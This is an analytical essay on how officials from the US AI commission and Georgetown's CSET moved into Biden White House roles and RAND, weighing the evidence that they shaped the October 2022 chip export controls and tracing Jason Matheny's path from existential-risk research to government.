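# How people from the US AI commission and Georgetown's technology center moved into the Biden White House and RAND

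## The institutions, the people who moved, and how influence can be tested

In the late 2010s the United States government began to treat artificial intelligence as a national security problem, and it took much of its early advice from two new organisations. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019. By the end of 2021 several of their people held posts in President Biden's White House, where they worked on the export rules of 7 October 2022, which restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. They later worked on the president's wider AI policy. Two officials from this group then went to RAND, a large research organisation with close ties to the government.

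Their careers are easy to trace, but it is much harder to tell which ideas they brought with them: that America must stay ahead of China, that the most powerful AI models are dangerous whoever controls them, that machines may soon match people at most mental work, or some combination of these.

### What each institution can do

Congress asked the commission, a temporary body, how AI could strengthen national security. The subject was broad, and agencies were free to ignore the commission's advice. Its final report of March 2021 ran to some 750 pages and included a call for export controls on China, according to Noah Berman and Eliot Chen's history of the chip rules in The Wire China, a news magazine.

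CSET is a think tank, so it has no formal power either. Its researchers write papers, brief officials and sometimes testify. Saif Khan, a CSET semiconductor specialist, testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee at a hearing on competition with China (CSET, *Saif Khan*). CSET's founding director was Jason Matheny, and its main early funder was the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Gregory Allen, a senior adviser at the AI centre of another Washington think tank, told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential bodies outside government in thinking through these policies.

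The National Security Council (NSC) is the president's staff for coordinating foreign and security policy across departments. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues export rules. NSC staff cannot, but they can call the departments together, draft the options and take a dispute to the national security adviser. In 2023 the Commerce Department proposed letting the chip company Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to one the administration was about to ban. Three other agencies and the White House blocked the proposal, according to one person Berman and Chen interviewed. This power is real, but it depends on the president, who can withdraw it. In 2025 the second Trump administration closed the NSC's technology directorate and replaced it with a team on supply chains.

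The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and coordinates science policy among the agencies. Its documents often set out aims without binding anyone. One example is the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a white paper that came out before ChatGPT. In an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Ben Buchanan, then the White House special adviser on AI, credited the OSTP team under Alondra Nelson with leading the work on the Blueprint.

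RAND is a nonprofit that dates from 1948. About a year after Matheny took over, it had nearly 2,000 employees and annual revenue of more than $350 million, according to the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*. It runs four federally funded research centers, three for the Defense Department and one for the Department of Homeland Security. RAND's introduction for Japanese readers says these centers get access to classified and proprietary data, staff and facilities on terms that ordinary contractors don't. Philanthropic money pays for work on questions that RAND considers too big or too new for its clients. RAND's president has no power to give agencies orders, but he can direct a large research staff to study a subject, and some of them have access to classified government data.

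### Six careers

The table lists posts held by six officials whose names recur in accounts of Biden's AI policy. It leaves out the date of a post if the official biographies don't give one.

| Person | Before the Biden administration | In government from 2021 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm; NSCAI commissioner from 2018; founding director of CSET from 2019 | March 2021 to June 2022: deputy assistant to the president, with posts at the NSC and OSTP | President and chief executive of RAND from July 2022 |
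| Tarun Chhabra | Pentagon speechwriter, 2013–15; NSC staff, 2015–17; Brookings Institution, 2017–19; CSET senior fellow | 2021 to 2025: NSC senior director, later coordinator, for technology and national security | Head of national security policy at Anthropic and visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, both by February 2026 |
| Saif Khan | Technology lawyer; CSET research fellow | NSC director for technology and national security, by 2021; also adviser to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and to the Commerce Secretary | Fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank |
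| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown professor and CSET senior fellow | White House from 2021, first as an NSC director for technology and national security; special adviser on AI, June 2023 to January 2025 | Assistant professor at Johns Hopkins |
| Chris McGuire | State Department expert on Russian nuclear arms; NSCAI director for research and analysis | Adviser at the State Department and OSTP; NSC deputy senior director for technology and national security | Senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations |
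| Jeff Alstott | IARPA programme manager | NSC director for technology and national security; OSTP assistant director for technology competition and risks | Founding director of RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, in post in April 2025 |

Job titles suggest the group was more closely connected than in Berman and Chen's account, which describes it as fanning out across the NSC and OSTP. All six held an NSC post with "technology and national security" in its name, though not all at the same time, and the posts formed a chain of command from coordinator through senior director to director. ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory, lists Matheny's titles in full, and they include the coordinator's job. Chhabra held that job later, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. People who already agreed about computing power were therefore working for one another, which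 probably gave their ideas more influence than if they had been scattered across the White House.

Of the six, only Buchanan and Khan seem to have been new to government. McGuire was a career official, and the commission was one of his many postings, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted when it hired him. Matheny had run a government research agency before he founded CSET, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny*. Chhabra had worked on Obama's NSC staff, and the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Tarun Chhabra* gives the dates. Khan held a visiting post at the University of Maryland while he served on the NSC, according to ARLIS. The Institute for Progress's *Saif Khan* lists his later jobs in Congress and the Commerce Department, before he joined the institute.

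Alstott is an exception, because his biography for a Singapore government conference, SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), mentions neither CSET nor the commission. He is linked to the others through IARPA and the White House, and then through RAND, where his center merged with a biosecurity center on 1 October 2025.

The last column of the table bears on how far to trust what these people now say. Chhabra works for Anthropic, which builds frontier AI models, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026) confirms the post. Buchanan's main job is academic, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan* shows, but he has disclosed that he also advises Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies.

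### Three ideas that are easy to run together

The competition frame is the view that AI matters to national security mainly because the United States must stay ahead of China. Buchanan said in Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025) that AI has military and intelligence uses he wants America to have before China does, "full stop". That argument doesn't require a belief in human-level AI or a fear of accidents. He made the separation explicit in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, where he defended the chip controls because the same chips are used for nuclear weapons work and cryptology. Buchanan's own beliefs about AI go well beyond this, but an official who didn't believe human-level AI was possible and didn't worry about rogue models could have approved the same controls.

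Frontier-risk concern is the worry that the most capable AI models could cause severe harm, through misuse or loss of human control, whoever builds them. Researchers at RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, studied one part of this problem. They looked at more than 1,100 publicly available AI tools for biology from 76 countries, shortlisted 57 at the frontier of capability, and put 13 of those in the highest category of concern for misuse. Many of the riskiest were fully open source. A reader could take these findings seriously without expecting human-level AI or caring much about who wins a race with China. The example fits the definition a bit loosely, because these tools are specialised and most of the policy argument concerns general-purpose models, but the worry about misuse is the same.

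AGI expectation is the belief that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost all cognitive work) may come soon. It can lead a person to favor racing, caution, or neither. Matan Chorev, who heads RAND's division on global and emerging risks, comes close to favoring neither in RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026). He expects "transformative change", potentially very soon, and wants governments to prepare for it. He also doubts that winning a race would bring much advantage, since he and his colleague Salman Ahmed concluded that the United States and China will both struggle to turn an AI lead into geopolitical dominance. Chorev is an imperfect example because he speaks of transformation rather than AGI, and he thinks a failure to prepare could be catastrophic for humanity. Still, he worries more about unready governments than about a particular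 dangerous model or a Chinese lead.

The people in the table mix these ideas. RAND's *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022) says that when Matheny arrived at RAND, his short list of priorities included both making democracies more competitive and preventing technological disaster. Alstott's title at OSTP included both "competition" and "risks". This mixing makes it hard to infer what people believe from the policies they support. Someone can support a limit on chip exports because they want a lead over China, because they want fewer actors training dangerous models, or because they expect AGI within a few years and hope to gain time.

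### Five tests of influence

A strong claim that a person carried an idea into policy has to pass all of these:

1. The person stated the idea before taking office.
2. The person then held a post from which they could act on it.
3. The government adopted a policy of that kind.
4. The text of the policy matches what the person had proposed.
5. The policy would probably not have happened without them.

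Dated publications show whether someone held an idea early. In the summer of 2020, Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington should shift its focus from data to compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. The article is evidence, independent of any later account from him, that he held this view before 2021.

Job titles are a rougher guide to whether someone could act. An NSC director drafts papers for a senior director, who needs the national security adviser to listen, so a director's proposals stall without a willing superior. In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan gives much of the credit for the chip controls to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who listened to a small group of specialists while most of the White House was busy with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Buchanan also told CSIS that the government moves much faster when the chief of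 staff's office cares about something, and by then he was working in that office.

The fact that a policy followed a proposal is weak evidence of influence by itself, because think tanks propose nearly everything eventually. A close match in the text is better evidence. Many people could have come up with the slogan "limit China's access to chips" independently. A plan that names the same equipment and uses the same legal instrument, such as the foreign direct product rule, is much less likely to be a coincidence. That rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

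Even a perfect match between a policy's text and an earlier proposal is poor evidence of why officials wanted the policy, though it is good evidence of where its measures came from. In the CSIS interview, Allen pointed out to Buchanan that officials must give the reasons the law requires but need not give all their reasons. The stated reasons for the October 2022 controls were China's military modernisation and its nuclear weapons, and Allen asked whether Buchanan had also had frontier AI in mind. Buchanan said he had long been convinced that frontier AI mattered for national security, but he declined to speak for his colleagues.

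The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened otherwise, and many confident accounts of influence are weak on this point. The first Trump administration had already used the foreign direct product rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Berman and Chen report that the future Biden officials were instructed to start work on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition, so someone above them wanted such controls before they took office. By the same account, extending the plan to AI chips was a critical addition. Quite possibly, then, the group was dispensable for the rule's equipment controls but essential for its chip controls. Even if a policy would have been adopted without a particular person, that person may still have mattered by supplying the technical detail or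 getting the policy out a year earlier.

### Where the evidence is weak

Much of what is public about these decisions comes from people who took part in them, speaking years later, and people tend to remember their own decisions favorably. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that many hypotheses he brought to the White House in 2021 "have come true". They may well have, but he chose which ones to recall, and he did so after Nvidia had become one of the most valuable companies in the world, when his earlier views were easy to defend. The same interview includes less flattering remarks, which deserve more weight for that reason. He says that he started on AI around 2014 because he found it intriguing, without knowing where it was heading, and that the team would have done better in 2022 to use the measure of chip performance it adopted a year later.

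Criticism of the administration by its former members is less self-critical than it first appears. Chhabra prepared Senate testimony that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or rapidly enough to maintain America's lead, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*. But Chhabra was among those driving the controls, and Buchanan describes his own view as "always maximalist", so saying that the government should have gone further implies that its most hawkish officials were right. Chhabra was also by then speaking for a company with a stake in the question.

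The witnesses are not independent of each other either. Buchanan credits Chhabra, Khan and McGuire. Allen, who vouches for the influence of CSET and the commission, has known Buchanan since about 2016, when both were writing on AI at Harvard. Berman and Chen drew on a wider group of more than two dozen current and former officials, but many spoke anonymously, so an outsider cannot check how many belonged to the same circle. This doesn't mean that anyone is lying, but five friendly accounts of one meeting may amount to little more than one account. A paper from 2020 is therefore stronger evidence than even many interviews from 2025.

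Selection is the other problem, and better interviews would not fix it. These six people are worth writing about because they rose and a big policy followed. But CSET and the commission had many other staff, and the commission's 750 pages held many other proposals. Suppose that fifty analysts had each pushed one idea in 2020 and that three of the ideas had become policy by luck. Those three analysts would look prescient, and a study of them alone could not show that they were lucky. A fair test would start with everyone who had a proposal in 2020, including people who joined the government and failed to get theirs adopted, and count how many had any success.

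Some of those losses are recoverable. Buchanan recalls Matheny asking whether the team could find ten more openings like the one in chips. Buchanan says they later did something similar for biology, but he knows of nothing else on that scale. He also describes a more aggressive option on chipmaking equipment, which was to impose a near-total ban under the foreign direct product rule without waiting for the Dutch and the Japanese. The administration did not take that option in October 2022, though he would have liked to go further on equipment.

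## Where the commission's members and staff went

The commission published the names of its members and staff, which makes it possible to look beyond the few who reached the White House. It listed its fifteen commissioners and the officials or committees that nominated them. NSCAI's *Staff List* includes 44 employees, 29 of them in research and analysis, as well as interns and several dozen outside contributors.

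### Five careers out of 59

The table covers five of these 59 people: commissioner Jason Matheny and four employees. It counts a person more than once if they held more than one kind of job.

| Destination after the commission | Confirmed | Who |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Council staff | 2 | Matheny, Chris McGuire |
| White House science office (OSTP) | 3 | Matheny, McGuire, Tess deBlanc-Knowles |
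| Other agencies | 2 | deBlanc-Knowles (National Science Foundation), Seth Center (State Department) |
| Special Competitive Studies Project | 2 | Center, Kevin McGinnis |
| Investment | 1 | McGinnis (America's Frontier Fund) |
| Technology companies | 0 | |

The other 54, including 26 of the 29 researchers, have not been checked, though most of them probably have public biographies. These numbers are therefore minimums. At least two of the researchers reached the White House, and the true figure could easily be several times that. The four employees are also a poor sample, because people with prominent jobs are the easiest to notice.

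The table leaves out two moves that often appear in accounts of the commission. Yll Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, is usually said to have gone to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that the commission's chair, Eric Schmidt, set up to continue its work. Gilman Louie, a venture investor and commissioner, is usually said to have gone to America's Frontier Fund, which invests in technologies it considers strategically important. Both moves are plausible but need to be confirmed against an official biography.

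### Did the commission supply the Biden team?

Matheny appears to be the only commissioner who took a senior staff job in Biden's White House, though confirming this would require checking the other fourteen careers. It would not be surprising, because the commission was not assembled to staff a future administration. Members of Congress or their committees nominated twelve of the fifteen commissioners, and two of Donald Trump's cabinet secretaries, James Mattis and Wilbur Ross, nominated the other three. Richard Burr, the Republican who then chaired the Senate intelligence committee, nominated Matheny. Some members, such as Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, had little obvious reason to want a White House staff job.

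Other commissioners may have joined advisory boards after 2021, as people of their standing often do. Those seats shouldn't count as staff posts, because board members meet occasionally to make recommendations, much as the commissioners had already done on the commission. They don't help draft policy every day, as an NSC director does.

The claim holds up a little better for the staff. The Wire China names five people who had joined the administration by 2021 and worked on the chip controls: Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Matheny and McGuire. Four came from CSET, including Matheny, who also belonged to the commission. McGuire came only from the commission. On this evidence, CSET supplied most of the team and the commission added one important member, though the list is a journalist's selection and leaves out people who did less visible work.

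"Supplied" may also be the wrong word. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari thanked government departments for lending the commission civilian and military personnel, and three of the 29 researchers appear on the staff list with a military rank. If one of these people was working in government a year later, they had probably returned to their employer, though the commission may have changed what they thought.

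### Chris McGuire's route to the NSC

McGuire is the best case for the commission's influence, but even his case is uncertain, because someone with his record might well have worked for Biden if the commission had never existed. He worked at the consulting firm McKinsey before becoming a career official, and he served in government as special assistant to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, among other posts. CFR says his government career spanned three presidents.

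The Council on Foreign Relations' *Chris McGuire* gives dates only for the last of these posts, deputy senior director for technology and national security at the NSC, which he held from 2022 to 2024. Before that, he was a senior adviser at the State Department and at OSTP. The Wire China has him in the administration by 2021, so he probably held at least one of those jobs between leaving the commission and joining the NSC. OSTP is more likely, because the magazine describes the group as spreading across the NSC and OSTP. The State Department job could have come before or after the commission.

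At the NSC, McGuire coordinated policy on AI, semiconductors and technology competition with China, and he helped manage the directorate for new technologies. His work covered export controls, rules for American investment abroad, and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases of American companies. Export controls and the committee had made up half of the commission's chapter on protecting technology.

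McGuire became deputy senior director in 2022, but according to The Wire China, Biden had signed off on the chip controls by early that year. If McGuire influenced the decision itself, he probably did so from an earlier post. He more likely shaped the details of the rule that came out that October and its revision a year later. His employer's biography credits him with crafting and implementing all of the administration's semiconductor export controls, which probably overstates his role, as such biographies tend to do. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the controls.

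The Wire China describes him as leading the commission's research, but his title was director for research and analysis, which DeBlanc-Knowles and McGinnis also held. So he was one of several directors, and the title alone doesn't establish that he wrote the chip recommendations.

McGinnis has a better documented claim to them than McGuire. According to *Kevin McGinnis* (America's Frontier Fund), he co-led the commission's work on microelectronics and on promoting and protecting American technology advantages. His co-lead may have been McGuire, who described the work as shared when he told The Wire China that "we had a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain", but he said this only in 2025, when the idea was already famous.

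### The routes his colleagues took

DeBlanc-Knowles also went to the White House, but she worked on a different part of the commission's agenda. After the commission she joined the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, according to a biography from AFCEA (2024), an association for military communications and intelligence professionals. The NSF then lent her to OSTP, as the professional body for privacy specialists, IAPP, confirms on its page *Tess deBlanc-Knowles*. She was a senior policy adviser there for more than two years, and the NSF announced her next job, as special assistant to its director for AI. She later moved to the Atlantic Council, the Washington think tank where she had once been chief of staff.

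At OSTP she co-chaired the task force on a National AI Research Resource, which was meant to give researchers outside the big companies the computing power and data that AI research needs. This closely matches the commission's advice. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work worried that only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to make the largest breakthroughs, and asked for shared access to cloud computing.

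The match is little evidence of her own influence, though, because Congress had ordered the task force in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, before the commission's final report came out, according to the White House's *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021). OSTP would have had to run it no matter who worked there. The task force was also a federal advisory committee, so its members could write a road map but couldn't pay for the computers. DeBlanc-Knowles could influence the road map, but she had more direct control over two other documents whose preparation she led: a national strategy on sharing data while protecting privacy, and the 2023 update of the government's plan for AI research.

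Center led the writing of the final report. He then became a senior adviser at the Special Competitive Studies Project and went from there to the State Department, according to *Dr. Seth Center*, a page from Sunnylands, a California foundation that hosts diplomatic meetings. The State Department appointed him deputy envoy for critical and emerging technology to set up a new office, according to an announcement carried by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. He later became acting envoy. The table doesn't count him under the NSC staff because he worked there earlier in his career.

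The State Department's *Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* described the office's mission as furthering America's "competitive advantages" in new technologies, and called it the department's focal point for both strategic competition and work with allies. But this language of competition was common in Washington by then. Center could have brought it from the commission, or the department could have hired him because he already used it.

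McGinnis, the only person identified in his biography as head of the commission's chip work, left government. He had worked at the White House budget office, overseeing defense and intelligence spending, and in the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, where he helped run a machine-vision contest. After the commission he became head of technology and policy at America's Frontier Fund. He also has a post at Arizona State University and advises the Special Competitive Studies Project. A fund is a sensible place to pursue the commission's goal of getting public money and private companies to work together on chips. But it has no say over export licenses, so he could do nothing there directly about the commission's best-known chip proposal.

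### Two generations ahead

NSCAI proposed "remaining two generations ahead of China in cutting-edge microelectronics design and fabrication" in its *Blueprint for Action*, the detailed plan for the final report's chapter on protecting technology. A generation here is one step in the industry's progress towards smaller, denser circuits. The plan relied partly on speeding up America's own progress, and included a tax credit for domestic chipmaking. Schmidt and Work suggested that reviving domestic production might take $35 billion of federal money.

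The other part of the plan was to slow China down. NSCAI's *Chapter 14* states openly in its summary that the commission wanted export controls to hold back competitors' industries as well as deny them particular items. The commission thought controls on AI algorithms would probably fail because algorithms were already widely available. It considered hardware a better target, and chipmaking equipment the best one.

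Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, but an older type, argon fluoride immersion, can still make chips at what the industry calls the 16-nanometre node and below. China bought 29 percent of the world's imports of chipmaking equipment between 2014 and 2018, but none of the largest or most sophisticated manufacturers were there. The commission wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a policy of "presumptive denial" for both types of machine, under which officials refuse a license unless the exporter gives them a good reason to grant it. The policy would also cover specialised parts such as light sources and mirrors. China would then struggle to build advanced factories and to repair the machines it already had.

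The commission was much more cautious about the chips themselves. It warned that sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors would probably do substantial damage to American industry and might make the country less competitive overall. For high-end AI chips, it recommended only "end-use" controls, which forbid a particular use of a product instead of its sale. American companies would certify that their chips weren't being used for mass surveillance and report their sales to China. These rules were meant to keep American firms out of human rights abuses, and the commission conceded that they wouldn't stop a determined adversary from getting the technology.

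The October 2022 controls went well beyond this. The administration set a presumption of denial for exports of high-performance chips to China and acted before the Dutch and Japanese had agreed to join. It had also given up the commission's goal. In September 2022 Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said staying "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible", as The Wire China reports.

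So the commission's text could be a source for the equipment half of the policy, though the Trump administration had already pressed the Dutch on lithography. It can't be the source for a near-total refusal to sell China the best AI chips. McGuire could still have been a source for that refusal, because a report that fifteen commissioners agree on doesn't reliably show what one staff member believes. He told The Wire China that Trump's officials had shown Washington had the tools to "cut the Chinese off", which is much blunter than the commission's advice to be "judicious". Either he was already more hawkish than the report in 2020 or he became so later.

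### General AI, "decades away"

The commission wrote much less about artificial general intelligence (AGI) than about chips. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) has a paragraph on the subject. It said that existing systems were good at narrow tasks, whereas people can carry a skill from one task to another and use common sense, and that some researchers use the term AGI for the goal of getting past this limit. The report expected more general AI to have an enormous economic, social and security impact, but described breakthroughs as "decades away and in no way guaranteed". It still said the United States should study the problem and work towards solving it.

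That line comes from the draft, and the commission may have reworded it before March. The commission kept the section, with the same opening sentence, in NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*. Earlier in the same chapter, it admitted that forecasting AI is difficult, noting that five years before, few people would have predicted systems that could write text almost indistinguishable from a person's. It still didn't make AGI a reason for urgency. It argued for hurrying because of China and AI that already existed or soon would.

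The draft paragraph on general AI doesn't mention losing control of such a system. The commission took misuse seriously, though. Schmidt and Work feared that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort" in future conflicts, and they expected criminals and terrorists to use them too. But the draft's examples are deepfake software that anyone can download, malware and cheap drones. These tools are dangerous because they are common, while frontier-risk concern is mostly about a few very capable models that only a handful of companies can afford to build. Safety rules can cover those companies, but they do little about software that people already have.

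In the draft, the commission also expressed some worry about AI that fails. It called some current systems "narrow and brittle", wanted rigorous testing, and warned that badly designed autonomous weapons could increase the risk of escalation. An official who had absorbed these warnings would have been ready to demand tests of AI before the military used it. But the warnings alone would not have led that official to demand tests of whether a commercial model might help someone build a biological weapon.

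McGuire, deBlanc-Knowles and Center could all have come away from the commission seeing AI as a competition. McGuire could also have taken the idea of equipment controls from it, and deBlanc-Knowles the case for shared computing. None of them could have got the idea that AGI was imminent from the commission's report. If McGuire came to believe that while coordinating AI policy at the NSC, he got it from colleagues, his own reading or watching the models improve. Matheny's interest in catastrophic risks, by contrast, began years before the commission.

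## Jason Matheny from existential-risk research to the White House

In 2007, eleven years before Congress created the commission, Jason Matheny published a paper arguing that protecting humanity from extinction could be very good value for money. He was then a doctoral student in health economics and worked on biological weapons and pandemics at the Center for Biosecurity, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Jason G. Matheny, MBA, MPH*. The paper's example was asteroids, but he later thought about government jobs, and apparently about chips, in much the same way.

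### The price of a year of life

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, took a common method from health economics, comparing projects by their cost per year of life saved, and applied it to disasters that would kill everyone. He argued that such disasters may be very unlikely, but preventing one also saves all the people who would have been born afterwards. He searched two databases of academic papers and found almost nothing on whether preventing extinction was a good use of money.

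In his example, an asteroid big enough to wipe out humanity hits the Earth about once every 100 million years, so the chance in any one century is about one in a million. He assumes that a $20 billion system would halve this risk for a century, and that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion. Extinction would eliminate 16 quadrillion years of life. Halving a one-in-a-million risk would save 8 billion of those years on average, at $2.50 each. American health programs commonly spend more than $100,000 to save a year of life. Even if humanity had only 1,000 years left, the asteroid system would cost $4,000 per year of life saved.

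Nearly all of this value comes from people who don't exist yet. If we counted only 10 billion people alive today, each with 40 years left, the system would cost about $100,000 per year of life saved, which is unremarkable. Many people would object to counting future lives in this way. Even those who do count them needn't put preventing extinction first. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective*, Alexandrie and Eden show that in standard population models, other interventions also have lasting benefits and can be at least as cost-effective.

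The arithmetic is also much less reliable for the dangers Matheny later worked on. Geologists can estimate how often large asteroids hit, but there is no comparable record of engineered pandemics. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) did a similar calculation for biological threats and found costs from about 12 cents to $1,600 per year of life, depending on how the risk was estimated. Even the top figure is cheap, which helps explain why people who accept the premises find this kind of argument compelling.

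### From Oxford to IARPA

Matheny had wanted to be an architect until he read a World Bank report on preventable deaths and went into global health. He was working in India in 2002 when scientists built a polio virus from scratch. Some of his colleagues had helped eradicate smallpox, and saw that somebody might now recreate it. In *RAND's Matheny on the Science & Art of Public Policy*, he told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk that he then tried 26 versions of the email address of Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's long-range strategist. Marshall wrote back and introduced him to national security work.

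He also spent time at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom led research on threats to humanity's survival. Matheny (2017) gave his reasons for leaving research in a talk to effective altruists, people who try to work out where their money and careers will do the most good. He thought that Bostrom and others were better at it than he was, and that he could do more by getting them funding. In 2009, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IARPA’s New Director Wants You to Surprise Him*, he joined IARPA, which pays outside laboratories to do research for the intelligence agencies. He became its director in 2015.

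In the 2017 talk, Matheny applied the reasoning of his asteroid argument to government jobs, counting dollars instead of lives. Someone with a 10 percent chance of affecting a $10 billion decision influences $1 billion on average, and he said that even fairly junior officials sometimes had this kind of influence. One of his program managers had more than $50 million to spend on ways of spotting dangerous sequences in orders for synthetic DNA. Matheny named the NSC and OSTP among the organisations that mattered most for catastrophic risk, and less than four years later he held posts in both. He may have had a plan, though not a very specific one, since he also recommended the Pentagon, the CIA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

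At IARPA, Matheny added questions that program managers had to answer about their proposals. According to Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023), they had to estimate how long a rival country would need to turn the technology into a weapon, and say whether America would regret developing it if it leaked. They also had to consider whether defenses could come first. Matheny thought it prudent to assume at least a 10 percent chance that somebody would steal even a highly classified technology.

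These questions make it hard to put Matheny in either the competition camp or the risk camp. They concern threats from American inventions as well as from a rival state, and sometimes the right answer is for America to hold back. He gave cyberweapons and biological weapons as cases for extreme caution, because an open society is more exposed to them than its rivals are.

### What he said about China, accidents and AGI

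His public statements changed most on China. He didn't mention it when he discussed AI with Eaves (2017) in a December 2016 interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. By September 2020 he was running CSET and sitting on the commission, and he had much to say about China. In *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, & the Workforce*, Matheny (2020) told the House Budget Committee that the United States led the world in AI by most measures. He said that "imitating China is not a winning strategy" and wanted the United States to build on what had produced its lead, including its openness to foreign scientists and its alliances.

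He also asked for the United States and its allies to jointly enforce export controls on the equipment needed to make advanced chips, but he didn't propose withholding the chips themselves. He cited a paper that Khan had co-written at CSET in support of the controls, and elsewhere in the testimony he cited one on alliances by Chhabra and others. Matheny, Khan and Chhabra were all working for Biden by the end of the following year.

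The request for export controls is surprising because Matheny had told Eaves in the 2016 interview that he doubted treaties on the movement of goods or information could control biotechnology, cyberweapons or AI. He thought the ingredients were too widespread. Nobody could stop deep-learning algorithms from spreading, for example. Chipmaking equipment is the exception, since the United States and its allies made more than 90 percent of it. He may have changed his mind about controls in general, but more likely he had found the one part of AI that a few governments could restrict.

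By 2023 he was also describing this bottleneck as a way to make AI safer. He told Hammond-Errey, in *Synthetic biotech, DARPA for intelligence and AI regulation*, that cloud companies could check who was using their computers and whether a customer was training something like a cyberweapon. By then he had left the White House, and ChatGPT had made large models famous. In the 2020 testimony he defended the equipment controls as a way to keep democracies at the leading edge, and didn't connect them with safety.

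His worries about accidents and misuse changed much less. In 2016 he feared biological accidents more than bioterrorism because he thought people who mean no harm far outnumber those who do. He thought of AI similarly and compared its risks to "digital Flubber", after the chaotic goo in a film comedy. Such a system would do exactly what its programmers told it to, which might be very different from what they wanted. He used the comparison again in Nextgov's *This is Why the IARPA Director Doesn’t Worry About Self-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and added that simple attacks could fool most machine-learning systems in common use. He wanted the field to adopt the habits of computer security, where people try to break systems to fix them.

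When Matheny testified before Congress in 2020, he reduced all this to a recommendation about research budgets. He said that federal money should go to neglected work such as safety and testing, and that the government's standards institute should run a national test bed for AI. He described no disasters. The hearing was about jobs and economic recovery, which probably explains much of the difference.

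He was consistently cautious about AGI. When Eaves asked him about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he called some of the concerns legitimate but not immediate, and said that researchers should start on safety measures they might need in 20 years. That is close to the commission's view that general AI was decades away. But he also talked about systems slipping out of control, which the commission's draft did not. He wanted research on how to keep a self-modifying system's goals from drifting away from what its designers intended. The 2020 testimony doesn't mention AGI. In a RAND profile published a few weeks after he arrived there from the White House, he hoped to reduce the risk of human extinction, but the threat he described was a synthetic virus. These statements don't suggest that he expected AGI within a few years, either when he entered the White House or when he left.

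### Three titles in two offices

Matheny became deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security in March 2021. He was also the NSC's coordinator for the same subject and OSTP's deputy director for national security, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology. An official told the site that the administration wanted new technologies to be "safe, secure, and beneficial to free societies". Sullivan used the same words on Twitter after a briefing from the commission, so the phrase may not have been Matheny's, though it suits him.

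Having a post in each office probably helped Matheny most by giving him time to think. He told Schneider that NSC staff worked under "the tyranny of the immediate". If the president was meeting an ambassador, somebody had to prepare him, however little the country mattered in the long run. OSTP staff had more time to study supply chains, work out how rivals would respond to an American move, and think about AI safety and biosecurity. But OSTP lacked the NSC's power to call the departments together. Someone with a post in each could have OSTP work on a problem for months and then put the answer on the NSC's agenda. Matheny described this advantage only in general terms, so it isn't clear how often he did this.

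His position also let him recruit, and he hired Buchanan. A coordinator can't follow every subject himself, and writing an export rule takes people who know which chips to name. Matheny credited the chip rule to a team with deep technical knowledge, to advance work by CSET and other think tanks, and to the heads of many agencies, who had to agree.

Matheny's influence at the White House had clear limits. He stayed for only fifteen months and left before the chip rule came out. The NSC also didn't adopt forecasting, which he knew more about than almost anything else he worked on. At IARPA he had run forecasting tournaments that showed how to improve predictions about world events, and he told Statecraft that he would have loved to have such a tool at the NSC, where officials make very big decisions while short of sleep. He wanted a permanent team there to predict how China would react to American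 policies, but in 2023 the NSC still had none. It isn't known how hard he pushed for these ideas while he worked there.

The chip controls were a success by comparison. Matheny asked about finding ten more openings like them, which is consistent with the thinking in his asteroid paper. If some interventions are thousands of times better than others, as Matheny believes, it makes sense to look for more of the best ones before refining the one already found. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that chips were so far ahead of anything else because these opportunities follow a power law, in which very few account for most of the effect.

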